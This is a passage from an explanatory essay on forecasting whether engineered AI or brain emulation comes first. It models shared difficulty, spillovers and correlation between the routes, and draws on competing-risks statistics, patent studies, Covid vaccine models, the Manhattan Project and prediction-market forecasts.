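With *v* = 1 and ten years of waiting, the expected *Z* is 1/2.1, or about 0.48. Engineered AI's expected hazard rate falls from 10% to 4.8% a year, and emulation's falls from 1% to 0.48%. Engineered AI's chance of coming first is still 91%, because *Z* cancels out of *Za*/(*Za* + *Zb*). A difficulty that slows both routes in the same proportion therefore changes the expected dates without changing either route's chance of coming first.

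Davidson's rule for years of failure is the one-route version of this formula. His number of "virtual successes", which he also calls *v*, is 1 divided by the variance used here. With two routes, the formula pools the failures, and most of the evidence comes from the route that was more likely to succeed. In the ten-year example, engineered AI's failure to arrive counts ten times as much as emulation's, even in the forecast for emulation.

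Shared difficulty also makes very long waits more likely. The chance that neither route arrives within 50 years is 0.4% if the rates are known exactly, but 15% with *v* = 1.

If engineered AI arrives, the expected *Z* immediately rises by a factor of 1 + *v*, here a doubling, but the wait has already lowered it. An arrival after two years leaves emulation's expected hazard rate at 1.6% a year, while an arrival after ten years leaves it at 0.95%, slightly below where it started. Late success is therefore evidence, on balance, that the problem is harder than first estimated, even though it proves that the problem is solvable.

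### Help from the first arrival

Even if the hazard rate doubled to 2% a year, the median wait for emulation would be 35 years. Emulation would therefore follow engineered AI closely only if the new AI helped build it. *Futures with Digital Minds* lists such help among the factors behind its forecasts, and forecasts that emulation will likely come in the distant future or after human-level AI, if at all.

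Suppose that the arrival of engineered AI multiplies emulation's hazard rate by 50, from 1% to 50% a year. The median wait for emulation is then 1.4 years, and the chance that it arrives within five years is 92%. Its chance of coming first is still 9%, because its hazard rate rises only after engineered AI has arrived.

| Model | Chance that emulation comes first | Chance that emulation arrives within 20 years |
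|---|---|---|
| Independent routes | 9% | 18% |
| Engineered AI multiplies emulation's rate by 50 | 9% | 86% |
| The same, with shared difficulty (*v* = 1) | 9% | 63% |
| The same multiplier without shared difficulty, but engineered AI's rate is only 2% | 33% | 43% |

In the last row, an obstacle unrelated to brains slows engineered AI. Emulation becomes almost four times as likely to come first but half as likely to arrive within 20 years.

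*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models mostly drafted and human researchers checked, suggests that progress and stagnation in deep learning may not have symmetrical effects on emulation. The report does not model this, but the spillover example produces such an asymmetry, and its direction depends on the period. In the example, emulation has a 30% chance of arriving within five years. That chance would rise to 92% if engineered AI arrived today and fall to 5% if engineered AI turned out to be impossible for reasons specific to that route, so the arrival of engineered AI has the larger effect. Over 20 years, its impossibility has the larger effect, cutting emulation's chance from 86% to 18%, while its arrival today would raise that chance to almost 100%.

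A fixed multiplier is crude because it lets emulation arrive the day after engineered AI, with no time for laboratory work. Adding a minimum gap of one year raises the median wait from 1.4 years to about 2.4. The multiplier could also be less than 1, if lost commercial demand slowed emulation more than technical help sped it up. If engineered AI halved emulation's hazard rate, emulation's chance of arriving within 20 years would be 13%, lower than if the routes were independent.

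### Progress towards an unknown threshold

Hazard rates change only when something arrives or fails to arrive, but forecasters also watch benchmarks and brain maps. To use that evidence, a model can assume that capability on each route rises at some average speed, with random ups and downs, and that human-level AI arrives when capability passes a threshold. The AI Futures Project does something similar for its Automated Coder milestone, using time horizons to estimate how much effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) the milestone requires.

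Suppose engineered AI's capability doubles twice a year and everyone knows the threshold is ten doublings away. If we ignore random variation, it will arrive in five years. If the speed rises to four doublings a year, it will arrive in two and a half, and the chance of arrival within three years goes from zero to 100%.

A change in speed matters less when the forecaster knows less about the threshold. Suppose the median guess is still ten doublings, but the 90% range runs from about 2 to 52 (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of 1). The same increase in speed then raises the chance of arrival within three years from about 30% to 57%. If the standard deviation is 2, the chance rises from 40% to 54%.

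Reaching a new level without producing human-level AI is also evidence that the threshold is high. In the example with a standard deviation of 1, the median distance remaining after six doublings is 8.8 doublings, rather than the four a forecaster might expect, because the first six have ruled out the lowest thresholds.

A model of two routes needs one correlation between their speeds and another between their thresholds. Cheaper chips could speed up progress on both routes. If human thought takes more computation than people expect, both thresholds could be higher. A correlation of 0 means that two quantities are unrelated, and 1 means that they always move together.

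Suppose that emulation's median wait is 40 years. Suppose also that the logarithms of the two routes' speeds have a correlation of 0.2 and equal spread, and that the logarithms of their thresholds have a correlation of 0.5 and equal spread. If engineered AI climbs twice as fast as expected, emulation's expected speed rises by 15% and its median wait falls to about 35 years. If engineered AI reaches human level after five doublings instead of the expected ten, emulation's median threshold falls by 29% and its median wait falls to about 28 years. A fast climb is evidence only about speed, and nobody can learn that engineered AI's threshold was low until it reaches human level.

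Correlation also affects which route is likely to come first. Suppose the median wait is 5 years for engineered AI and 40 for emulation, and the 90% range for each runs from about a fifth of its median to five times it. If the two waits are unrelated, emulation has a 7% chance of coming first. With a correlation of 0.5 between their logarithms, the chance is 2%, and with 0.8 it is about 0.05%. Emulation comes first mostly when engineered AI is unexpectedly slow and emulation is not, and this is less likely the more the routes have in common.

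This does not contradict the gamma model, in which shared difficulty did not affect the order, because *Z* added uncertainty on top of each route's own luck in that model. Here the total uncertainty about each route is fixed, so making more of it shared reduces the part due to the route's own luck. A forecaster who says that the routes are "more correlated than people think" needs to specify whether the shared uncertainty adds to each route's own luck or replaces some of it.

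### Shared inputs and funding

A correlation does not show why two routes move together, and the reason determines what a piece of news means. A causal diagram records the reasons as arrows from causes to effects:

```
how hard intelligence is ----+--> progress in engineered AI
                             +--> progress in emulation

cheaper chips ---------------+--> progress in engineered AI
                             +--> progress in emulation

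progress in engineered AI ---+--> better tracing software --> progress in emulation
                             +--> investors' hopes

investors' hopes ------------+--> next year's money for engineered AI
                             +--> next year's money and staff for emulation

next year's money -------------> next year's progress on the same route
```

Results and funding affect each other, which would create a loop in the diagram. The diagram avoids this by treating each year separately, so that this year's results affect next year's funding.

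Suppose both routes speed up after chip prices fall. The lower prices already explain the speedup, so it is much weaker evidence that intelligence is easier to reproduce than people thought. A forecaster without the diagram might draw that conclusion anyway.

Cheaper chips would bring emulation sooner only if computing is the last requirement to be met. In Sandberg's model, computing comes last in 56% of the cases where emulation arrives. With the older data on computing prices, it comes last in only 32%, and neuroscience comes last in 51%. The strength of this arrow therefore depends on which price data the model uses.

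Sandberg also notes that his model probably should have an arrow linking scanning and neuroscience, since better scanners would speed up neuroscience and better neuroscience would improve scanning. Such links between a route's requirements make the route more likely to succeed. In the earlier example of three requirements at 50% each, the chance that all are ready would rise from 12.5% to 50% if they always succeeded or failed together. Obstacles shared between routes, however, make it less likely that at least one route succeeds.

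A funding cut can make a problem look harder than it is. Suppose a weak year halves a field's budget, and progress is proportional to the square root of funding. Progress then slows by 29%, even if the problem is no harder than before. A forecaster who ignores the budget will treat the slowdown as further evidence of difficulty, and investors who read that forecast may cut the budget again.

The diagram also distinguishes a stall that forecasters observe from one that somebody causes. If governments ban work on engineered AI for ten years, the only evidence about difficulty from that decade is emulation's failure to arrive, because engineered AI was not attempted. In the gamma model, emulation's expected hazard rate after those ten years is 0.91% a year, compared with 0.48% after ten years in which work on both routes continued without success. The ban also gives emulation a decade without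 competition, but emulation is so slow in this example that its overall chance of coming first rises only from 9% to 17%.

### Cross-impact analysis and fault trees

Forecasters have tried to handle linked events since the 1960s. *Cross-Impact Method* (Gordon, 1994) traces the best-known technique to *Future*, a board game that Gordon and Olaf Helmer designed for an aluminium company. Each card showed a possible event and its probability, and players rolled a 20-sided die to see whether it happened. If it did, the back of the card listed how much the probabilities of other events rose or fell. Gordon and Hayward turned the game into a computer program in 1968 and ran it many times, counting how often each event occurred.

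In later versions, experts estimate the probability of each event and then its probability if each of the others happens. The program converts the probabilities into odds and multiplies them, which keeps every result below 100%. In one of Gordon's examples, one event's probability rises from 25% to 60% if another occurs. Its odds go from 0.33 to 1.5, so the other event multiplies them by 4.5.

The most useful part of a dependency model for comparing routes is a check for contradictions. If event 1 has probability P₁ and event 2 has probability P₂, the chance of event 1 given event 2 cannot exceed P₁/P₂. Suppose a forecaster gives engineered AI a 90% chance of arriving by 2060 and emulation a 5% chance. If engineered AI arrives by 2060, emulation's chance of arriving by then is at most 5/90, or about 5.6%. That forecaster cannot consistently expect engineered AI in the 2030s and emulation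 a few years later. People who forecast the two routes separately could easily make this mistake.

The method needs 90 estimates for ten events and 1,560 for forty, and Gordon warned that "the chances for falling asleep before completion are high". He also doubted whether people judge conditional probabilities any better than ordinary ones. And because the method handles only pairs of events, it cannot represent the possibility that cheap tracing software helps emulation only if somebody also pays for thousands of microscopes.

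The original program is also unsuited to questions about order. It works through events in a random sequence, so in half of the runs it determines the outcome for emulation before the outcome for engineered AI. A simulation has to move through time year by year to show which route comes first.

Fault trees, which engineers use to trace how combinations of failures could cause an accident, have a similar limitation. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) applies them to AI, treating new designs, brain-inspired AI and emulation as alternative ways to build the first self-improving system. Several conditions must hold whichever way people build it, including that such a system is possible at all. The tree represents this shared difficulty as a yes-or-no condition. It is good for finding obstacles that the routes have in common, but it has no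 dates, and Barrett and Baum did not assign probabilities. They also added decisions, such as setting up review boards for risky research, so the diagram distinguishes choices from chance events.

### Research races in which people learn from failure

Economists have studied what happens when several teams pursue uncertain projects and watch each other's results. *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2004) models players who divide their effort between a safe option and a risky one. The risky option is either good for everyone, in which case it pays off at random times, or bad for everyone, in which case it never pays off. One success proves that it is good, while every year of failed effort makes all the players more pessimistic.

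Klein and Rady (2008), in *Negatively Correlated Bandits*, change one assumption so that exactly one of the two players' risky options is good. In their example, one drug company thinks a virus causes a disease and another thinks a bacterium does. If only one company does research and it fails, the other becomes more optimistic. If both do research and both fail, neither learns anything.

These assumptions give very different forecasts. Suppose that each route starts with a 50% chance of being workable, that a workable route has a hazard rate of 10% a year while people work on it, and that ten years pass without an arrival. The table shows the chance that emulation is workable:

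| How the routes are related | Only engineered AI was tried | Both were tried |
|---|---|---|
| Both are workable or neither is | 27% | 12% |
| They are unrelated | 50% | 27% |
| Exactly one is workable | 73% | 50% |

The claim that emulation's prospects improve when engineered AI fails needs something like the assumption in the bottom row. Nobody has a good reason to believe that exactly one of these routes can work. Success in machine learning does not make brains impossible to copy, and both routes could fail for the same reason. People may make this assumption because only one route can come first, so a setback on one route does improve the other's chance of coming first.

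Research races also show why a field may stop too early. Each team benefits from the others' results, so each prefers that someone else pay for the experiments. Suppose a project has a hazard rate of 10% a year and would, if workable, pay three times as much as the safe option, and investors discount future income by 5% a year. Under the formulas of Keller and colleagues, two teams that cooperate keep going until the chance that the project is workable has fallen to 9%. Two self-interested teams, in the equilibrium where they behave alike, have given up completely by the time it reaches 14%. About one in seven of the projects they abandon at that point would have worked, so a field that has run out of money may still be promising.

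In Klein and Rady's model, exactly one of the two teams' projects is good, so the teams can't both be very pessimistic at once. When the possible reward is large enough, at least one team always continues, and they eventually find the answer. Researchers whose routes share a difficulty could all become pessimistic at once and stop.

### Milestone maps

All these models treat a route as a single project, or at most a single climb. *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) instead proposes that experts list the milestones on the way to some major event and draw an arrow from one milestone to another if progress on the first allows progress on the second. A milestone with many outgoing arrows, or one that lies on the only path to something important, is a "canary", an early warning that faster progress may follow.

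Milestones with arrows into more than one route would tell us the most about several routes at once. Discovering the rules by which synapses change is an obvious candidate, since both emulation and brain-inspired AI may need them. An automated microscope that could scan a whole brain in months would have an arrow mainly into emulation, so it would be better evidence that the order in which the routes will arrive has changed.

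Cremer and Whittlestone applied the method to human-level AI using interviews with 25 experts about the limitations of machine learning. They drew the arrows themselves and call the result far from definitive. One of their three canaries was flexible memory, which they expected to unlock the ability to keep learning from new data. By mid-2026, AI could handle whole programming projects, although Wiblin had found no progress on continual learning. This shows that AI can advance a great deal without a canary appearing, but it does not refute the map, because AI still falls short of human level.

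The maps also lack timescales, as Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledge. An arrow means that one advance makes another possible, and the wait between them could be a month or thirty years. A forecaster could add a hazard rate to each arrow, which would turn the map into a detailed version of the spillover model. But nobody knows the dozens of rates this would require, so a milestone map is better for deciding which links to include than for calculating dates.

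### What common claims assume

| Claim | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| "AI is stuck, so emulation will come first." | The obstacle is specific to engineered AI and lasts for decades. Emulation can keep going without AI's tools and money, and brain-inspired AI does not get there before it. |
| "AI is stuck, so emulation is further away too." | The routes share the difficulty, or emulation was relying on help from human-level AI. A ban or a funding cut supports only the second reason. |
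| "AI has taken longer than expected, so its lead over emulation has shrunk." | Engineered AI has slowed by a larger factor than emulation. A difficulty that slows both in proportion leaves the order unchanged. |
| "AI is improving fast, so human-level AI is near." | The threshold is roughly known and lies on the scale that people are measuring. |
| "AI is improving fast, so emulation must be getting close." | Engineered AI will actually reach human level and will then speed up emulation enormously, or its tools already remove emulation's main obstacle. |
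| "Emulation will arrive soon after human-level AI." | The spillover is large, the physical work takes years at most, and somebody still wants to pay for it. Emulation's overall chance by any date must be high enough to be consistent with this. |
| "If governments stop AI, emulation will win." | The ban lasts long enough for emulation to finish without AI's help, and it does not also cover emulation or brain-inspired AI. |
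| "Every attempt has failed for decades, so no route will work." | The attempts were serious and well funded, and they failed because of something that all the routes share. |

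## Can the dependence between routes be measured?

A dependency model needs a number for how strongly the routes are linked. A statistical result from 1975 shows that this number can't be determined from which route arrives first and when, even if someone could watch thousands of such races.

### Why the winner of a race reveals so little

Medical statisticians have the same problem with causes of death. Suppose an animal can die of either of two diseases. Each would kill it at some age if the other didn't exist, but researchers see only the earlier of the two ages and which disease caused the death. They want to know whether the two ages are related, for instance because a frail animal is vulnerable to both diseases.

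Tsiatis (1975) proved in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks* that such data cannot show whether the ages are related. For any pattern of deaths, some model with unrelated ages fits perfectly, so a good fit is no evidence that the ages are unrelated. In one of Tsiatis's invented examples, the ages are related, and an animal exposed only to the first disease has a 37% chance of living to age 10. A statistician who assumed the ages were unrelated would calculate 14% from the same deaths, even with correct arithmetic.

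The same thing happens with routes to human-level AI. The earlier shared-difficulty model has starting hazard rates of 10% a year for engineered AI and 1% for emulation. In a rival model with no shared difficulty, both rates fall over time on a fixed schedule. With the right schedule, the two models give exactly the same probabilities for which route arrives first and when.

The two models still imply different ways of updating a forecast on news. If engineered AI arrives after two years, emulation's hazard rate doubles to 1.6% in the shared-difficulty model but stays at 0.8% in the rival model. If governments banned engineered AI today, emulation would have a 33% chance of arriving within 50 years in one model and a 16% chance in the other.

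First arrivals do set some limits on the chance that emulation would arrive by a given date without competition. That chance must be at least the chance that emulation arrives first by then, and at most the chance that either route arrives by then. *The marginal distributions of lifetime variables which right censor each other*, by Bedford and Meilijson, traces these limits to earlier work by Peterson. In this example, the limits for 50 years are 8% and 85%, which are too far apart to help.

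*The identifiability of the competing risks model* (Heckman and Honoré, 1989) gives conditions under which extra information makes it possible to measure the dependence between risks. Researchers need data on many cases that differ in something that affects their risks, such as a patient's age or treatment. The race to human-level AI provides at most one case, with one history of funding and chip prices.

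The losing route can still arrive later, but by then human-level AI may have sped it up or caused it to lose funding, so its arrival date won't show when it would have arrived alone. Evidence about the dependence between routes has to come from other sources, such as progress before any route arrives, the history of other technologies, or expert judgment.

### Progress that spreads between fields

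Patents are the largest record of how progress in one field affects another. Each patent cites earlier ones, and these citations roughly indicate what the inventor built on.

In *Innovation Network*, Acemoglu, Akcigit and Kerr (2016) analysed 1.8 million US patents. They used citations from 1975 to 1994 to map which fields draw on which. They tried to predict each field's patents in 1995–2004 from earlier patenting in the fields it draws on, leaving out citations within the same field.

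These predictions explained 55% of the variation in patenting between fields, though some of that only reflects large fields staying large. When Acemoglu and colleagues compared each field with its own average and removed trends common to all fields, the figure fell to 14%. A 10% rise in predicted patenting then went with about 8.5% more actual patents across 36 broad fields, but only 3–4% more across 353 narrow ones. They also found that growth in the fields that supply an invention predicted more than growth in the fields that use it, which suggests that ideas flow from one field to another.

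In a harder test, Pichler, Lafond and Farmer (2020), in *Technological interdependencies predict innovation dynamics*, forecast yearly patents in about 650 fields up to 2017, starting from 2002. Using the links between fields reduced the average error by about 20 percentage points compared with standard forecasts based only on each field's own past. The reduction was 28 points when they also supplied the true later growth of the linked fields. Without that later data, the links made forecasts better in 63% of fields and significantly worse in 18%.

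The 28-point figure comes closest to measuring how much to change a forecast for emulation after learning that machine learning has sped up. But it doesn't show that one field caused the other's growth, since cheaper chips could have sped up both.

In both studies, links between fields depend on shared methods, and a shared goal alone does not create one. Acemoglu and colleagues found that a field responds to its ten most important sources and that the effect fades beyond those. Kerr (2016) adds in *Innovation network*, a summary of the work, that advances rarely have much effect on very distant fields. Brain mapping relies on machine learning to trace neurons but contributes very little to it. The patent evidence therefore supports a link from engineered AI to emulation and a much weaker one in the other direction.

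The size of the link is harder to apply here. Suppose brain mapping gets 20% of its outside ideas from machine learning, and machine learning's output doubles while everything else stays the same. By the estimates of Acemoglu and colleagues, brain mapping's output would rise by between 7% and 17%. But these estimates are averages over ordinary inventions, so they will miss the effect of a tool like PATHFINDER that relieves a field's main bottleneck.

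It may also miss breakthroughs in general. Acemoglu and colleagues left open whether large leaps spread the way ordinary inventions do, and Pichler and colleagues used a fixed list of fields, so they could not represent a technology that creates a new field. Human-level AI would be an extreme example of both a large leap and a technology that creates a new field.

Citations are an imperfect measure too, because patent law and examiners influence them. *A new mapping of technological interdependence* (2023) avoids this by comparing the wording of 6.5 million patent abstracts. But no patent study can detect a difficulty shared by the routes to a goal that nobody has reached. Patents are evidence only about spillovers, and even there, patent counts don't measure how much closer each invention brings a field to its goal.

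### Many vaccines against one virus

The race for a Covid-19 vaccine is closer to the race for human-level AI in that many teams pursued the same goal by different methods. Governments had to decide how many vaccines to pay for before any had worked. That decision depended on how likely the vaccines were to fail together, so planners had to estimate that probability.

Ahuja, Athey and colleagues (2021), in *Preparing for a Pandemic*, describe a model from August 2020 in which a vaccine has to clear four obstacles:

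- A vaccine against the virus must be feasible at all (90%).
- The vaccine's platform, meaning its general technology, must work. They gave 80% to four long-established platforms, 60% to RNA vaccines and 40% to DNA vaccines.
- The particular version of the platform must work (80%).
- The individual vaccine must succeed. This had a 50% chance for vaccines in final trials and 14% for those not yet tested in people.

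Success meant large-scale manufacture as well as approval. An RNA vaccine in final trials therefore had a chance of 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5, or about 22%. Because vaccines share some of the obstacles, the model also implies how far news about one should change the odds for another:

| Vaccine in final trials | Chance before any news | If another RNA vaccine in final trials succeeds | If that vaccine fails |
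|---|---|---|---|
| RNA, same version of the platform | 22% | 50% | 14% |
| RNA, different version | 22% | 40% | 17% |
| Viral vector (an established platform) | 29% | 32% | 28% |

Engineered AI and emulation are more like vaccines built on two different platforms than like two RNA vaccines. In this kind of model, when one platform succeeds, the other's chance of success is divided by the probability of overcoming the obstacle they share. A 20% chance would rise only to 22% if that probability were 90%, but to 40% if it were 50%.

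So the structure of the vaccine model applies well to human-level AI, but the 90% does not. For *COVID-19 Vaccine Predictions* (2020), McDonnell, Van Exan and colleagues interviewed 16 experts, most of whom thought a Covid vaccine would be easier to develop than the average vaccine. They knew about related viruses, and infected people seemed to develop some immunity. No one has similar experience with human-level AI.

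McDonnell and colleagues also asked the experts how one vaccine's success or failure would change their view of others on the same platform. Many struggled to answer. Of the seven who answered for RNA vaccines, four thought the link was weak, one medium and two strong. Only one expert answered for DNA vaccines. When too few experts answered, McDonnell and colleagues assumed a medium link.

Their model turned these answers into a rule. After one success in final trials, the estimated chance of success for that platform moved part of the way towards 100%, and after one failure, part of the way towards zero. The step was an eighth of the distance for a weak link, a quarter for a medium one and half for a strong one. One success would raise an RNA vaccine's chance of passing its final trial from 47% to 54%, and a viral vector vaccine's from 50% to 75%. Success on one platform did not change the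 estimates for the others.

### How the vaccine forecasts turned out

The first Covid-19 vaccine to be authorised was an RNA vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech (CEPI, *Delivering Pandemic Vaccines in 100 Days*, 2022). It took less than a year. Ahuja and colleagues had rated RNA less likely to work than four older platforms, but RNA vaccines are quick to design, and the platform most likely to work is not necessarily the fastest.

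By the middle of 2022, European regulators had also approved viral vector, protein and inactivated-virus vaccines, and India had authorised a DNA vaccine for emergency use. One vaccine's success did not guarantee that others on the same platform would succeed. CureVac's RNA vaccine gave disappointing results in its final trial in 2021, after two other RNA vaccines had done very well.

McDonnell and colleagues predicted a less than 2% chance that a strict regulator would approve any vaccine in 2020, and a 50% chance by the end of April 2021. They counted conditional approvals but not emergency authorisations, and the European Union gave the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine a conditional approval in December 2020.

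The model may have made this error partly because it left out a link between the vaccines. In 30% of its runs, a common setback slowed all final trials, but it included no shared advantage that could speed them all up. All the leading vaccines in fact benefited from urgent regulators, a great deal of money and a virus so widespread that trials produced results quickly. The experts may also have been too pessimistic about each vaccine separately. We can't tell these explanations apart from one pandemic, for much the same reason that we can't tell from one race whether two routes are linked.

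Comparing diseases is more informative. Several vaccine platforms worked against Covid, but none that researchers had seriously tried against HIV had worked in more than thirty years, so the difficulty of the target evidently affects all platforms at once. For a new disease that nobody understands, a planner should expect platforms to succeed or fail together much more often than the Covid model implied. Human-level AI is more like that disease than like Covid, which is a reason to assume that the routes to it share a fairly large part of their difficulty. However, engineered AI and emulation have less in common than vaccine platforms, which all have to provoke the same immune system and, for Covid, mostly targeted the same protein.

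### Rival methods that became one production line

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, also backed several methods at once. One type of bomb needed uranium rich in uranium-235, a form that makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium. The two main forms of uranium are chemically almost identical, so engineers had to separate them by their slight difference in weight.

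In 1942 nobody knew which method would work on a large scale. The project's leaders pursued gaseous diffusion, which pumps uranium gas through porous barriers, and electromagnetic separation, which bends beams of charged atoms. They dropped a third method, the centrifuge, after mechanical problems. In 1944, with the two main methods behind schedule, they added thermal diffusion, which uses a temperature difference in a liquid to separate the forms of uranium.

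None of these methods produced enough bomb-grade uranium by itself in time, so the engineers used them in sequence. The thermal diffusion plant enriched the uranium slightly, the gaseous diffusion plant enriched it further, and the electromagnetic plant brought it to bomb grade. The uranium in the Hiroshima bomb came largely from this combined process.

Three methods that each fall short can still reach the goal together if one can use what another produces. A model in which each method either succeeds or fails would have missed this. Combining methods was easy with uranium because every plant worked on the same material. Routes to human-level AI can be combined only in some places. Fruit fly models, for example, pair a wiring diagram with machine learning, but a half-finished brain scan is no use in building a language model.

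The first route to succeed may not be the one that is most used in the long run. Other methods of enriching uranium beat the centrifuge during the Manhattan Project, but engineers improved it after the war, and it is now the main method. The Manhattan Project is only one case, though, and it is famous because it worked. Parallel efforts that all failed are easier to forget, so a forecaster who learns from well-known successes will probably overestimate how much parallel methods help.

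### Forecasts that depend on human-level AI

Some forecasters have estimated how likely emulation is if human-level AI arrives. On Metaculus, will_aldred (2024) asked, *Five years after AGI, will human mind uploading have happened?* In late 2025, the combined forecast of 76 people was 1%.

*Conditional on no AGI, will a human brain be uploaded before 2053?* is a play-money market that Harlan Stewart set up on the opposite case. Traders bet on whether someone will emulate a human brain before 2053 if no other human-level AI exists first. The price implied a 38% chance.

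Human-level AI seems to make emulation much less likely, even after adjusting for the very different lengths of time the two numbers cover. A 38% chance over 27 years is about 1.8% a year, which would give 8.5% over five years, still far above 1%.

This result is unreliable, because traders had exchanged only a few hundred units of play money in the market. Eth, who had hoped in 2017 that emulation would come first, commented that he had since become much more pessimistic. He gave about a 1% chance that emulation would come first, by 2053, and a 60% chance that other human-level AI would exist by then. Dividing 1% by the remaining 40% gives emulation about a 2.5% chance by 2053 without other human-level AI, which is one-fifteenth of the market price and equals about 0.5% over five years. By Eth's figure, the Metaculus forecast of 1% would mean that human-level AI roughly doubles emulation's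 chances, while by the market's figure it would mean that human-level AI cuts them by almost 90%.

Eth's figure deserves more weight because he showed how he reached it. Similar markets suggest that the prices are mostly noise. *Will a successful human brain uploading technology be developed before January 1st, 2040?* stood at 10%, and *Will a human brain (mind) be successfully uploaded into a computer before 2045?* stood at 42%. Few people can have good reasons to think that five more years would raise the probability that much.

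Metaculus also has an unconditional forecast, *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* (2019). In late 2025, the median date from 173 forecasters was November 2073, and the middle half of the forecast ran from January 2042 to 2207.

Forecasters on the same site expected AGI in the early 2030s and gave emulation about a 1% chance of coming first. If they were consistent, their median of 2073 is the date for emulation in a world that has had human-level AI for about forty years, not the date for emulation without help from AI. They would then have to expect that AI will help little with emulation, or that people will have little use for emulation. More likely, many of them didn't think about AI when they answered.

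The early part of the forecast, which gives emulation a 25% chance of arriving by January 2042, is even harder to reconcile with the others. If emulation has only a 1% chance of arriving before AGI and a 1% chance of arriving in the five years after it, about 23 of those 25 percentage points must come from cases where AGI arrives before 2037 and emulation follows more than five years later, but before 2042. If AGI arrived in late 2033, emulation would be very unlikely until late 2038 and then quite likely to arrive within about three years.

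Different people made these forecasts at different times, and about different events. A simulation of a generic human brain might count as an emulation, but not as the upload of a particular person's mind. The contradiction shows that nobody can calculate the dependence between routes by subtracting one published forecast from another, but it doesn't show that any one forecaster was confused.

The 1% forecast may be reasonable by itself, because five years leaves little room for delay or lack of interest if the laboratory work alone takes a year or more.

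Even a careful conditional forecast would mix several causes. Human-level AI might not exist in 2053 because intelligence is very hard to reproduce, because governments banned the research, or because a war stopped it, and each cause has different implications for emulation.

### Questions that would separate the causes

Experts could give much more useful answers if someone asked the same people about the same event and date, and changed only one assumption at a time. The answers below are invented:

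| What the expert should assume | Chance of emulation by 2060 |
|---|---|
| A treaty freezes engineered AI at today's level | 15% |
| Engineered AI stays at today's level until 2045 despite full funding | 9% |
| Engineered AI reaches human level in 2032, but nobody may use it for brain research | 18% |
| Engineered AI reaches human level in 2032, and anyone may use it | 50% |

The treaty gives no information about how hard intelligence is to build, so the drop from 15% to 9% and the rise from 15% to 18% both measure how much difficulty this expert thinks the routes share. The rise from 18% to 50% measures how much the expert expects AI to help. If an expert gave only the first and last answers, it would be unclear how much of the difference came from shared difficulty and how much from AI's help.

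People may find such questions too hard, as many of the vaccine experts did with an easier one. Dozens of shorter-term questions would at least show whose judgments about links between fields deserve trust. For example, forecasters could estimate how likely the cost of mapping a mouse neuron is to halve by 2029 if chip prices double by 2027, and how likely if they don't. One of the two conditions will turn out to be true, so someone can score the estimate made for it.

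Laboratories could measure spillovers directly. If some brain-mapping groups adopt a new tracing tool a year before others, comparing how many neurons each group maps per hour of human work would show how much the tool helps. The groups study the same biology, so a change in how hard brains are to map is unlikely to explain a difference between them. This comparison would be far more relevant than patent averages, though it would cover only one step of emulation.

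Shared difficulty is harder to measure because it requires comparing the routes on many goals that both attempt. The behaviours of small animals could serve as those goals. One team could train ordinary programs to follow an odour like a fly, hunt like a zebrafish or learn a maze like a mouse, while another tried to produce the same behaviours with models of the animals' brains. If the behaviours that took the first team longest also took the second team longest, that would be evidence that the routes share a difficulty.

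About 30 behaviours would usually be enough to detect a correlation of 0.5, but detecting one of 0.2 would take about 190. Models of the whole fly brain have so far succeeded mostly with a few simple behaviours. Even a clear result in insects would not show whether the same link holds for planning, language and the other abilities needed for human-level AI.
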